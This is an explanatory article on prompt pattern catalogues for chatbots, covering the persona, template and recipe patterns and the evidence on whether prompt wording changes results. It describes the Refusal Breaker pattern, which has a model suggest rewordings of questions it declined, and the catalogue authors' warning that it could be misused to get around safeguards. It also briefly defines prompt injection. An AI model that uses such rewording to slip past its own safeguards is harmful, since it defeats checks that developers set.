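# Prompt pattern catalogues for large language models: the persona, template and recipe patterns and how reliably they work

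## What is a prompt pattern?

A prompt pattern is a reusable way of wording an instruction to a chatbot. A catalogue entry for a pattern contains its name, the problem it addresses, the ideas the instruction has to get across, a sample wording and the known drawbacks. White, Fu and colleagues (2023), computer scientists at Vanderbilt University, introduced the term in *A Prompt Pattern Catalog to Enhance Prompt Engineering with ChatGPT*, which describes 16 patterns. In one of them, Flipped Interaction, the user tells the chatbot to ask questions until it has enough information to do a particular task. The entry format comes from software engineering, where programmers have kept similar catalogues since the 1990s.

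### How a chatbot turns a prompt into text

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces one token, the software adds that token to the text, and the model predicts again from the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end. A prompt is the text used to instruct the model. It affects the answer only because it is part of the text from which the model predicts.

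Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. After this phase, called pretraining, the model can continue documents of any kind but is not yet an assistant. *The persona selection model*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, explains that a pretrained model can still give rough answers if it is given a document laid out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and left to complete the assistant's lines. The rest of the training, called post-training, changes what those lines look like. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe a typical mix of methods, which may include further training on curated conversations, rewards based on human feedback, and training against a written specification of good behaviour. To teach a model to do what a prompt asks, developers train it on instructions paired with good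 responses, a step usually called instruction tuning.

Post-training also gives the model a default persona, the helpful and polite assistant that a chatbot plays unless asked to play another character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that the model learned to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines this one. They are less sure that this explanation is complete. A prompt that asks a chatbot to act as a lawyer or a pirate therefore has to move the model away from this default, though Lu and colleagues conclude from experiments on three models that post-training ties a model to it only loosely.

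The model receives a conversation as a single text made up of messages from different sources. Special tokens mark where each turn begins; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as structural delimiters that carry no meaning of their own. The user message is what the person types. The system prompt is a set of instructions that comes before the conversation. The application's developer usually writes it, and the user may never see it.

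Model developers train models to give the system prompt priority. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes rules for its models in the *Model Spec* (2025). Under these rules, an instruction from OpenAI outranks one from the application's developer, which outranks one from the user. If two instructions of the same rank conflict, the later one wins. The model's own earlier replies have no authority. (OpenAI uses "system" for its own messages and "developer messages" for what most people call the system prompt.) In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully follow the spec. The ranking means that the same pattern can have more or less authority depending on who uses it. White and colleagues developed their patterns as ordinary ChatGPT subscribers, so their prompts were user messages, which rank below instructions from a developer or OpenAI.

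All the text the model can refer to while it writes must fit in its context window, including the system prompt, earlier turns, any attached documents and the answer itself. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*, the company's current models hold up to a million tokens, but accuracy and recall get worse as the text grows, an effect it calls context rot. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds the window, OpenAI shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not notice.

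The typical prompt in *ChatGPT Prompt Patterns for Improving Code Quality* (2023), a companion paper from the Vanderbilt group, opens with a scoping phrase such as "from now on" or "for the next four prompts" and then sets ground rules, some of them conditional. White and colleagues call this programming the model. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but the words "from now on" change nothing inside the model. They work because the software sends the same text to the model again at every turn, and they stop working if that text drops out of the context window.

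### From software patterns to prompt patterns

Architects used patterns before programmers did. In 1977, the architect Christopher Alexander and his colleagues published *A Pattern Language*, which contains 253 patterns for towns and buildings. Each one describes a recurring problem and the core of a solution, loosely enough that a builder could apply it many times without building the same thing twice. Erich Gamma, Richard Helm, Ralph Johnson and John Vlissides, whom programmers call the Gang of Four, brought the approach to software in their 1995 book *Design Patterns*. Their Observer pattern, for example, deals with the case where several parts of a program must update whenever another part changes. The entry explains which objects the program needs and which of them notifies the others, but the programmer still has to write the code.

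These catalogues were useful partly because their entries had a fixed form. The outline in *Gang of Four Format (Gamma et al.)* has 13 headings, from the pattern's name and intent through to known uses and related patterns. A template from the Hillside Group, which runs conferences on patterns, turns the headings into questions for the author. Under "consequences", for instance, the author has to explain how far the pattern meets its objectives and what the trade-offs of using it are.

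White and colleagues boil the software form down to six parts and give each a counterpart for prompts.

| Part | In a software pattern | In a prompt pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Name and classification | A name for everyone to use consistently, and a broad class such as "structural" or "behavioral" | A unique name that ideally hints at the problem, and a category such as "Interaction" |
| Intent (for prompts, intent and context) | The purpose of the pattern | The problem and the goal, if possible without tying them to one subject area |
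| Motivation | The underlying problem and why it matters | Why the problem matters to someone talking to a model, and when the pattern should beat an improvised prompt |
| Structure and participants (for prompts, structure and key ideas) | The classes and objects involved and how they work together, normally in a diagram | The ideas that the prompt must convey to the model |
| Example code (for prompts, example implementation) | Code in a particular programming language | A sample prompt |
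| Consequences | Pros and cons | Pros and cons, sometimes with advice on adapting the prompt |

Flipped Interaction, a pattern in the Interaction category, illustrates each of these parts. Its intent is to have the model gather the information it needs for a task, and the motivation is that the model may be better than the user at identifying that information. The structure has two required ideas, which are that the model should ask questions to achieve X and that it should continue until a certain condition holds. Optionally, the user can specify how many questions to ask at a time, such as one or two. The sample prompt has ChatGPT question the user about deploying a Python program to Amazon's cloud service and then write a script to deploy it. Under consequences, White and colleagues warn that an open-ended version is easy to reuse but may lead to unnecessary questions, and that users who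 already know the requirements should state them in the prompt.

The shorter form has no heading for known uses, where a software catalogue lists real systems in which programmers had already adopted the solution. Such a list doesn't measure how well the solution works, but it does show that someone other than the author found it worth using. White and colleagues took their examples partly from prompts posted online and partly from their own work, and tested them all only with ChatGPT. Under the shorter form, they have to say where they expect a pattern to improve on an improvised prompt, but they don't have to report results. An entry's pros and cons are therefore best read as the judgement of experienced users in early 2023. White and colleagues did present the catalogue to the pattern community, in the proceedings of the 30th Conference on Pattern Languages of Programs in 2023.

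### Why the catalogue describes ideas and not wording

The structure was the hardest part to carry over to prompts. Software authors usually draw it in UML, a standard notation for program diagrams, but a prompt has no classes or objects to draw. White and colleagues considered using a formal grammar instead, which is a set of rules that defines exactly which strings of symbols are well formed. A toy grammar for Flipped Interaction might require "Ask me questions to", a goal, "until" and a condition, in that order. A program could check any prompt against it, and two people using it would write nearly the same thing.

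They rejected the idea for four reasons:

- Many people who write prompts are not programmers, and a description of a pattern should be readable for them too.
- People can phrase the same request in so many ways that no grammar will capture them all. The toy grammar above would throw out "Quiz me about my program and stop once you could write the script", which asks for the same thing.
- A prompt conveys ideas, and a description of it belongs at a higher level than the tokens that happen to express them.
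- Users can teach a model new notation in the middle of a conversation, for instance that an arrow between two letters stands for a link in a network. The author of a grammar cannot foresee that.

Instead of a grammar, White and colleagues chose "fundamental contextual statements", or contextual statements for short. These are plain sentences that list the ideas a prompt has to convey, like the ones for Flipped Interaction above, and users may put them in any words. In 2023 the group presented this approach as a proposal on an open research question. In a later revision of the catalogue, with a 2024 copyright, they write that they settled on it "after several iterations". They justify the choice by reasoning, and they expect users to find the statements intuitive.

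Most of that reasoning is sound. A grammar for everyday English requests would be either enormous or useless, and few people would read it. The third reason is weaker because it describes a prompt as a human reader sees it. The model receives tokens, so two prompts that express the same idea in different words are different inputs and may produce different outputs.

Suppose two people apply Flipped Interaction. One copies the sample prompt from the catalogue. The other writes, "Interview me, one question at a time, about where my Python program should run, and when you know enough, write the deployment script." Both use the pattern correctly, because both prompts contain the required ideas. The second user will probably get one question at a time, while the first might get one or ten, since White and colleagues call the number "semi-random" when the prompt leaves it open. They add that once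 a prompt includes other details of the task, users may have to experiment with the wording to get the right flow of questions.

Two people who apply the same prompt pattern will write different prompts, just as two programmers who apply the Observer pattern write different code, and this variation isn't a flaw in either pattern. But programmers can work out what their code will do because a programming language has fixed rules, while nobody can work out from a prompt how a model will respond. The analogy is weakest when White and colleagues hope that people will reuse prompt patterns across language models, much as programmers reuse a design across programming languages. Anyone who reports that a prompt pattern works has tried particular wordings on a particular model, and only measurement can show how far the finding extends to other wordings.

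### Pattern, prompt and prompt template

People often confuse prompts, prompt templates and prompt patterns, which differ in how much they specify. A prompt is a specific text. A prompt template is a text with gaps that an application fills in before it calls the model, such as "Summarize the following article in {language}: {article}". A prompt pattern specifies the ideas a prompt should express but leaves the wording and the data open. Many templates can apply the same pattern, and one template can combine several patterns.

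Most software uses templates to prompt language models. In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected 57,640 distinct prompts from Python programs on GitHub. They call these prompts transactional, meaning that a program runs them repeatedly in an automated process, whereas people usually write a chatbot prompt to use once. About 37,000 of the prompts came from calls to a popular programming interface that takes a prompt as a list of messages, each labelled with its source. Of those, 64% consisted of two messages, nearly always a system message followed by a user message. Basmov and colleagues infer that developers put fixed instructions in the system message and changing input in the user message.

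They also had a language model label the prompting techniques, and a manual check of 100 prompts found 98.5% of those labels correct. Assigning the model a role, as the persona pattern does, was by far the most common technique and made up over 45% of all instances. But a persona in a working application is typically one instruction among several. The average prompt contained almost seven separate instructions, and constraints and format requirements each outnumbered role assignments. The sample leaves out closed commercial software, which may differ.

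The literature doesn't always distinguish patterns from templates. *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023), a survey of the field, describes the catalogue as a collection of "prompt templates and patterns" that reduces the variability of improvised prompts. A template can do this because everyone who uses it sends the same words, but a pattern should reduce variability much less because its users write their own. "Template" has another meaning in the catalogue's Template pattern, where the prompt gives the model a layout with placeholders to fill in as it answers. White and colleagues renamed this pattern Output Template in the revised catalogue.

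## What does White et al.'s catalogue tell people to write?

Most of the 16 patterns in the 2023 catalogue consist of a few sentences that a user types before starting a task. White and colleagues took nearly all their examples from software development but expected the patterns to work in any field, including storytelling and educational games. The table groups the patterns by the original paper's categories.

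| Category | Pattern | What the user asks the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| Input Semantics | Meta Language Creation | Give a symbol or phrase the meaning that the user defines |
| Output Customization | Output Automater | Write a script that carries out the steps it recommends |
| Output Customization | Persona | Play a role and produce what someone in that role would |
| Output Customization | Visualization Generator | Write the input for a separate drawing tool |
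| Output Customization | Recipe | Turn a goal and some known steps into a full sequence |
| Output Customization | Template | Fill in a layout that the user provides |
| Error Identification | Fact Check List | List the facts an answer depends on, for the user to check |
| Error Identification | Reflection | Explain the reasoning and assumptions behind an answer |
| Prompt Improvement | Question Refinement | Suggest a better version of the user's question |
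| Prompt Improvement | Alternative Approaches | List other ways of doing the task |
| Prompt Improvement | Cognitive Verifier | Ask further questions and combine the answers into one |
| Prompt Improvement | Refusal Breaker | Suggest other wordings for a question it declined to answer |
| Interaction | Flipped Interaction | Question the user until it has enough information for a task |
| Interaction | Game Play | Run a game on a topic under the user's rules |
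| Interaction | Infinite Generation | Keep producing outputs from the same prompt |
| Context Control | Context Manager | Consider some topics, ignore others, or start over |

White and colleagues write that there are five categories, but their table has six. They leave Context Control out of the count but still describe it, and in an earlier list they leave out Input Semantics instead. The revised catalogue has the right number. The sorting is also loose in other ways. For instance, White and colleagues describe Reflection as having the model find errors in its own output, but the prompt only has the model give its reasoning and assumptions, so the user still has to find the errors.

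Many of the patterns set rules for the rest of the conversation. With the Output Automater, for example, a user might tell ChatGPT to write a Python script whenever its code covers more than one file. White and colleagues note that instructions may lose their effect as more output accumulates. They also warn that people could misuse the Refusal Breaker to get around a model's safeguards, and ask readers to use it ethically.

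### The persona pattern

The persona pattern is for people who know whom they would ask for help but not exactly what to ask for. A programmer who knows little about security can't list the flaws a review should look for, but can tell the model to act as a security reviewer. White and colleagues say the persona helps the model select what kinds of output to produce and which details to focus on. They don't claim in this entry that it makes the answers more accurate.

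The persona pattern has two contextual statements. In the first, the user tells the model to act as persona X, and in the second, to provide the outputs that X would create. X can be a job title, a fictional character, a historical figure or an object. The user can narrow the request in the second statement. A teacher, for example, might produce assignments, reading lists or lectures, so someone who wants a reading list should say so.

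In the sample prompt, the user begins "From now on, act as a security reviewer" and ends by asking for the outputs that such a reviewer would provide. Between these two contextual statements, the user tells ChatGPT to pay close attention to the security details of any code, an instruction that would make just as much sense without the persona. If the full prompt produces a better review than an improvised prompt does, the user can't tell whether the role helped or whether mentioning security was enough.

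A persona doesn't have to be a person. In one example from the catalogue, the user tells ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal, the window in which people type commands to a computer, on a machine that an attacker has broken into. White and colleagues turned this into a detective game by adding rules from the Game Play pattern. They listed seven things the attacker might have done, such as changing passwords or stealing information, and let the model choose. When they typed the command for listing files, ChatGPT invented a believable directory. When they opened the record of past commands, it invented a history in which someone had deleted a website's files and downloaded a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder back in.

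A game needs the model to invent things, but White and colleagues also list this tendency among the consequences of the persona pattern. A model in a non-human role may make assumptions, or "hallucinations", about its situation. ChatGPT, in the role of a database, asked for the structure of an imaginary table and could then fill it with imaginary people. None of the consequences they list concerns an ordinary professional role, such as a security reviewer, where an invented flaw would waste the programmer's time.

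White and colleagues also warn, though only in a footnote, that the model may disregard a persona based on a living person, or on someone considered harmful, because of its privacy and security rules. The revised catalogue moves this warning into the list of consequences. White and colleagues also recommend the Fact Check List to anyone working outside their own expertise, which they note may include users of the persona pattern. This is good advice, since the people with the most reason to use an expert persona are also the least able to check its answers.

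### The template pattern

A template is useful when the output has to fit a format the model can't know, such as a company's own form letter. For a standard format, White and colleagues say the user can name the format instead of using the pattern. They make an exception for JSON, a common text format for passing data between programs, because the same data can be arranged in many ways and a program may accept only one.

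The template pattern has five contextual statements, in which the user announces a template, explains what the placeholders look like, tells the model to fit its output into them, asks it to preserve the layout, and then supplies the template itself. White and colleagues recommend a placeholder style that was common in the training text, such as capitals or brackets. A meaningful name like NAME also shows the model what belongs there. Leaving a placeholder out indicates that the user doesn't want that information.

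White et al.'s sample template is a web address ending in /NAME/profile/JOB. When they gave ChatGPT the template and asked for a person's name and job title, it returned the address with "Emily_Parker" and "Software_Engineer" in those positions. The prompt specified where the name and job title should go but not how to handle spaces, and ChatGPT replaced them with underscores. This was sensible because a web address can't contain plain spaces, but a system that expected hyphens would have rejected the result.

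The main drawback of the template pattern is that it filters the output. Models often add useful explanations of their code or decisions, and a strict template removes them. White and colleagues advise users to weigh that loss.

White and colleagues found that ChatGPT typically followed the template, but asking it to preserve the layout might not stop it from adding text before or after. Getting rid of the extra text was harder and could require experimenting with the wording. A person will ignore "Here is your address:" above the address, but a program that tries to parse everything the model returns will fail.

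### The recipe pattern

The name comes from asking what to cook with the ingredients in the fridge. The user knows the goal and some of what goes into reaching it, but not the full list of steps or their order. The recipe pattern's five contextual statements are as follows:

1. I want to achieve X.
2. I know that I need to perform steps A, B and C.
3. Give me a complete sequence of steps.
4. Fill in any steps that are missing.
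5. Identify any steps that are unnecessary.

The fourth statement tells the model to make choices on the user's behalf. White and colleagues explain that without it, the model might just reply that it needs more information. The fifth is meant to catch mistakes in the user's list.

In White and colleagues' sample prompt, a user wants to deploy an application to the cloud, that is, run it on rented computers. The user already knows of two steps: signing up for an account with Amazon's cloud service, and installing the software the application depends on. The software would go on a virtual machine, a simulated computer rented from Amazon. White and colleagues point out that this second step might be unnecessary. If the application is already packaged in a container, a bundle that includes everything it needs to run, Amazon has a service that will run the container without the user managing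 a virtual machine.

White and colleagues write that the fifth statement will cause the model to flag the problem and drop the step. But under consequences, they warn that the model may look for a solution that includes the step, because the user named it, instead of flagging it as unneeded. They use the same virtual machine as their example. Both outcomes are plausible, but the prompt can't reliably produce both, and White and colleagues don't report which one they saw.

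The sample prompt also omits the most important fact, which is whether the application is in a container. Without it, the model has no basis for deciding whether the installation is necessary. The model could ask, but the fourth statement discourages that. White and colleagues acknowledge that users may not have a well-specified description of what they want to build, and in the revised catalogue they warn that a vague description can produce a plan that technically answers the request but misses what the user needed.

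### One task, prompted five ways

Suppose a small charity keeps its donor records on paper cards and wants to move them into a database. The plain prompt is a single question:

> How should our charity move its donor records from paper cards into a database?

With the persona pattern, the charity adds a role and asks for what someone in that role would produce:

> Act as a data protection officer. How should our charity move its donor records from paper cards into a database? Give us the advice that a data protection officer would give.

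People at the charity only have to know that raising privacy questions is someone's job, not which questions to raise.

With the template pattern, the question stays the same and the charity dictates the layout:

> How should our charity move its donor records from paper cards into a database? Use the template below for your answer. The words in capitals are placeholders. Fit your answer into them, keep the layout as it is, and repeat the line for each task.
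>
> Week NUMBER: TASK (PERSON)

The charity should now be able to paste the answer easily into a planning calendar. The template has no placeholder for reasons, so the answer probably won't include any.

The recipe pattern brings in what the charity thinks it already knows:

> We want to move our donor records from paper cards into a database. We know that we need to scan every card and hire someone to type in the details. Give us the complete sequence of steps, fill in any that we've missed, and point out any that we don't need.

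Of the two known steps, scanning may well be redundant, since a typist can work straight from the cards. A good answer would include this point, but a model with the bias that White and colleagues describe would schedule both scanning and typing.

All three patterns fit into one prompt:

> Act as a data protection officer and give us the advice that one would give. We want to move our donor records from paper cards into a database. We know that we need to scan every card and hire someone to type in the details. Give us the complete sequence of steps, fill in any that we've missed, and point out any that we don't need. Use the template below for your answer. The words in capitals are placeholders. Fit your answer into them, keep the layout as it is, and repeat the line for each step.
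>
> Week NUMBER: TASK (PERSON)

The combined prompt reads naturally, but it asks the model to point out unnecessary steps and gives it a template with no place for them. The model could add a note below the schedule, which would break the template. It could also list "do not scan the cards" as a task, or leave the scanning out without comment. On White and colleagues' account of placeholders, the last option is a fair reading of the prompt, but the charity wouldn't know whether the scanning had been left out as unnecessary or by mistake.

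The template limits the persona in much the same way. A data protection officer might help most by explaining why the charity shouldn't copy some of the records at all, but a line with a week, a task and a person has no room for that explanation. The persona also conflicts with the recipe. A careful officer would ask which country's law applies and what the donors had agreed to before planning anything, whereas the recipe tells the model to fill the gaps itself.

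The charity can repair most of this by extending the layout:

> Week NUMBER: TASK (PERSON)
>
> Step we can drop: STEP, because REASON
>
> Question to settle first: QUESTION

The repair works in theory because the problem was in one layout. But the charity had to foresee every kind of content that the persona and recipe patterns might call for, and it had wanted to use those patterns so that it wouldn't have to.

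### Is a recipe partly a template?

White and colleagues anticipated some of this. In the template entry, they warn that filtering makes the pattern hard to combine with others in the Output Customization category, which includes the persona and the recipe. Their example is the web address, which has room for one name and one job. A list of steps won't fit, and they write that combining it with a recipe "would not be easy (or likely possible)".

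Yet White et al. introduce the recipe pattern as a combination of the Template, Alternative Approaches and Reflection patterns. If a recipe already contains a template, it seems odd that the two should be hard to combine.

In the revised catalogue, White and colleagues explain that the recipe pattern borrows a structured output format from the template pattern, because it organises the user's information into an orderly sequence. The revision keeps the warning about the web address. The two claims can be reconciled, because a recipe needs a format such as a numbered list, and a particular template may or may not have room for one.

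But this makes "template" mean little more than "some kind of structure". A pattern's contextual statements define it, and the recipe's five contain no placeholders or layout to preserve. They also include no request for alternative approaches, although White and colleagues mention elsewhere in the entry that a user might want three different ways of deploying an application.

The revised version also changes the list of patterns that the recipe draws on. The list now consists of Template, Alternative Approaches and Question Decomposition, the new name for the Cognitive Verifier. It no longer includes Reflection, which White and colleagues had dropped from the catalogue. The recipe's five statements stayed the same, so the list is commentary on the pattern and doesn't help users decide what to write. A user who wants a recipe in a fixed layout has to include the template's statements as well,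 and make sure that the layout has room for the steps.

### What the advice rests on

White and colleagues tried all their examples, both found online and self-written, on ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of ChatGPT. They report no measurements of any pattern's effect, and they don't say how many times they ran each prompt, how often it did what they wanted, or how they judged the output.

White and colleagues write at the start of the catalogue that each pattern comes with "examples with and without the prompt", which would let a reader compare the two answers by eye. The persona, template and recipe entries contain no such comparison. For the security reviewer persona, they give the prompt but no review. For the template, they show one successful answer but none from a prompt without the template. For the recipe, they describe how the model would handle the unnecessary step but don't print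 a plan.

White and colleagues repeat the promise in an undated draft with 12 patterns, where they also say they omitted ChatGPT's output in most cases for brevity. The promise is absent from the revised catalogue, where they instead encourage readers to try the patterns themselves, preferably on ChatGPT-4, which they call more powerful and reliable than its predecessor. They also describe the patterns as "validated through successful application", which in context can only mean that they used the patterns and were satisfied with the results. Such experience is a good source of ideas to test, but satisfied users tend to remember the prompts that worked and rarely check whether a plain question would have done as well.

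### Later catalogues

White and colleagues expected their catalogue to change as models improved. They wrote in 2023 that some patterns might become unnecessary, new ways of managing conversations might replace others, and some might need more effort to keep working.

White et al. changed some of their pattern descriptions when they revised the catalogue. They originally justified the Visualization Generator by saying that language models generally produce text and can't produce images. In the revision, they say instead that a model may not draw certain images, such as scientific diagrams, accurately. The Context Manager originally included a prompt telling the model to ignore the whole conversation and start over. They kept that prompt but added that opening a new session might work better.

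The revised catalogue has 13 patterns. White and colleagues removed Question Refinement, Reflection and Game Play. They renamed the template, the Cognitive Verifier and the Context Manager, the last of which became the Context Conveyor. The contextual statements for the persona and the recipe are unchanged. Most of the new material is in the consequences, which are longer and have their own headings.

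The three missing patterns appear again in *Towards a Catalog of Prompt Patterns*, a successor paper by four of the same researchers (Schmidt, Spencer-Smith and colleagues). The paper also presents two new patterns for software requirements, which describe what a program has to do. In one, the model asks the user a question, turns the answer into a written requirement, and repeats this until it reaches a stopping point the user has set. In the other, the user supplies a list of requirements and the model picks out two that may contradict each other, explains why, and asks what the user meant.

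Schmidt and colleagues derived both from Flipped Interaction, much as a programmer derives a specialised class from a general one. At least the first does resemble Flipped Interaction. Its contextual statements still include the request for questions and the stopping condition, and add details about requirements. It is much closer to Flipped Interaction than the recipe is to the template.

Schmidt and colleagues call the understanding of how to use prompts "largely anecdotal" and warn that prompts which were once reliable may stop working as models evolve. They propose organising the knowledge into patterns, which they describe as "proven solutions". But organising anecdotes doesn't prove that the patterns work, and the only testing they mention is that they refined and tried the patterns on ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4.

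In *Promptware Engineering*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a formal specification for prompt patterns that would include the conditions under which a pattern applies, its expected effects on the model and its known failure modes. They also suggest shared repositories, in which each entry would record which model capabilities a pattern suits. A section on security would collect defences against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. These entries would have a place for results, which White and colleagues' format lacks. The proposal is still a research agenda, and someone would have to run the experiments to fill in the entries and rerun them when the models changed.

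### What vendors now advise

The companies that make the models also publish prompting advice, some of which overlaps with the three patterns. They still recommend personas, but modest ones. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, says that a role in the system prompt focuses the model's behaviour and tone, and that even a single sentence makes a difference. Its example is a helpful coding assistant that specialises in Python. OpenAI's *Prompting* likewise tells developers to put guidance on tone or role in the system message, which has priority over what the user types.

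Vendors have been less consistent about how much a role matters. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* (2025) lists role prompting among the older techniques that newer models need less. It advises against elaborate roles, such as a world-renowned expert who never makes mistakes, because they can make the model less helpful. It suggests that users name the perspective they want instead. Someone with an investment portfolio, for example, could ask for an analysis that focuses on risk tolerance and long-term growth, without mentioning a financial adviser. The middle sentence of the security reviewer prompt gave the same kind of instruction, telling ChatGPT what to pay attention to. OpenAI has since put role definitions, once dismissed as outdated, back at the top of its recommended prompt structure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5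 back*.

Anthropic advises developers to first describe the format they want, since its newer models can reliably match complex structures. Developers who need more certainty can use structured outputs, which constrain the response to a formal description of the required fields. Anthropic also calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format. White and colleagues' sample prompt includes an empty template but no completed example, so adding a filled-in address would be an easy improvement to try.

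Unwanted text before the answer is still a problem. Anthropic recommends telling the model to respond directly and using a program to strip out any introduction that remains. In November 2025, it was recommending prefilling instead, in which the developer writes the first characters of the model's answer. If the answer already starts with the opening brace of a JSON file, the model can't put an introduction before it. Anthropic's newer models return an error when a request ends with a prefilled answer. White and colleagues' forecast evidently applies to vendors' advice as well as their own.

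OpenAI's and Anthropic's advice on steps is less directly comparable because it concerns how the model does its own work, whereas the recipe pattern asks for a plan that someone else may carry out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* tells developers to describe the outcome and the constraints and let the model choose how to get there. Prompts written for earlier models often specify too much of the process, which can narrow the model's search or make its answers mechanical. Anthropic similarly finds that a general instruction to think thoroughly often produces better reasoning than a handwritten step-by-step plan. But the recipe's second statement also fixes part of the process in advance, which worried White and colleagues too. A user unsure about a step could call it a possibility instead of something they "know" they need.

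OpenAI's advice for people who use ChatGPT directly is even simpler. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*, a prompt can have four parts: a goal, context, an output format and boundaries. All are optional, and a short prompt often works. The goal corresponds to the first line of a recipe and the output format to a template, but the list doesn't include a persona.

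## How can anyone tell whether a prompt pattern works?

White and colleagues used their patterns and liked the results, but they didn't report what a plain question would have produced. Testing whether a pattern works requires giving a model the same tasks with and without it. Such a test is easy to set up but also easy to get wrong, because a change of wording, or even of punctuation, can change the results as much as the pattern does.

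### What a sound test needs

To test the security reviewer persona, for example, someone could collect 200 short programs, plant a flaw in half of them, and have a model review each program twice, once with the persona prompt and once with a plain request. The persona helps if the model finds more of the planted flaws without raising more false alarms about the clean programs.

The prompt without a persona needs as much thought as the one with it. For White et al.'s sample prompt, a fair baseline drops only the role and keeps the sentence about security, since either the role or that sentence could improve the review.

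Chatbots can also answer the same prompt differently each time, because they normally pick each token partly at random from the likely candidates. Testers therefore need to run each prompt several times. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language model evaluations fail, rerunning a prompt template tests only whether a result is repeatable, and testing whether it is robust requires changing things like the wording, the order of the answers or the conversation history.

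A result can be repeatable and still depend on the wording. In an experiment from *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked the most important genes from the same laboratory data under different prompts. Each prompt gave highly stable selections from one run to the next, but two prompts with nearly the same meaning led to different selections. Those prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the shift may have been a reasonable response to a different request.

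Testing a pattern takes more than testing a single prompt. White et al.'s contextual statements leave the wording free, so a claim about the persona pattern covers every prompt that conveys its two ideas, and a tester has to try a fair sample of them. For *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?* (2025), a comparison of prompting techniques on software tasks, six researchers prepared ten wordings of each technique, using ChatGPT to write the variations. Two researchers independently checked each variation against the technique's published description, and it was kept only if both accepted it. Even people who know a technique well can disagree about whether a prompt uses it, and the checkers' agreement was moderate, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.45 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

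The tester should also try several models, and decide what counts as success before looking at any answers. A tester who chooses the measure afterwards will nearly always find something on which the persona did better, such as the number of flaws found, the clarity of the explanations or the tone. Someone who compares 20 unrelated measures at the usual 5% significance threshold should expect about one "significant" difference even if the persona has no effect. A test that uses only single questions also doesn't show whether the pattern still has an effect twenty turns into a conversation.

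### How one wording can create or hide an effect

Suppose people phrase a task in only four ways, and a tester knows the exact percentage of correct answers for each. Pattern X makes no difference on average, while pattern Y adds four percentage points.

| Wording | No pattern | Pattern X | Pattern Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 74% | 80% |
| 2 | 78% | 73% | 78% |
| 3 | 73% | 75% | 79% |
| 4 | 75% | 74% | 75% |
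| Average | 74% | 74% | 78% |

Someone who tests only wording 1 will report that Pattern X adds four points. With wording 2, Pattern X seems to do harm and Pattern Y, which really helps, seems to do nothing. More questions or runs won't correct either mistake, because the figures for each wording are already exact.

A tester can also bias the comparison by putting more work into one prompt than the other. Suppose she revises the Pattern X prompt until it scores 75%, then compares it with her first plain question, which scores 70%. Even a useless pattern could appear to add five points this way. Testers can easily make this mistake in good faith, since they are usually more interested in the pattern than in the plain question.

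Differences of this size are realistic. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts, such as capitalization, spacing and the punctuation after a label like "Passage". They used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five solved examples in each prompt. For each task, they tried ten random layouts and subtracted the worst accuracy from the best. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, but it reached 76 points on one task with LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta.

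Layouts that suited one model often didn't suit another. When one of two sizes of LLaMA-2 led the other by at least two points, changing the layout put the other ahead by at least two points about 14% of the time. Sclar and colleagues concluded that a layout may not be good or bad in itself, and recommended reporting a range of results across plausible layouts.

Newer models have the same problem. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt, testing 30 characters, including commas and hashtags. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap between the best and worst character was 18 to 29 points for three small open models. For OpenAI's GPT-4o it was 46 points, from 33% with a question mark to 79% with an at sign. GPT-4o's average across the 30 characters was 69%, so the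 question mark was an unusually bad choice. Telling the model which character separated the examples made the results more robust.

Paraphrasing a prompt has similar effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which different paraphrases changed the models' scores and ranking. Better models seem less sensitive, but still affected. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which no format was always best and the more capable model depended less on the choice of format.

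The prompt can make little difference to how the strongest recent models perform, at least on a test where they already score highly. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), frontier models got 97–99% of the questions from the American law school entrance exam right, whether they had no prompt, an expert persona or a constrained format. Equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is small enough to ignore, showed that the variation was negligible. But a model that already scores 98% can hardly improve, so a persona might still help on harder questions. The equivalence tests were inconclusive for the small models, whose accuracy was lower and more variable.

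The same experiment produced a false alarm. One small model appeared sensitive to the prompt on the official test of 77 questions (p = 0.01), but the apparent effect disappeared on a larger set of 1,037 questions (p = 0.617).

### What to measure

Even with an answer key, measuring accuracy requires a person or program to work out which answer the model gave. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to prompt wording comes from this step. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 wordings and marked the answers in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method checks which option the model assigns the highest probability, without reading a written answer. The other method uses an LLM judge, a second language model that compares the written answer with the key.

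On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation across the 12 wordings of 28 points under traditional marking and half a point with the judge. The ranking of four open models also became much steadier with the judge, as the average correlation between wordings rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The instability came from crude marking rather than automatic marking in general, since on mathematics problems a program that could recognise equivalent formulas was about as stable as the judge.

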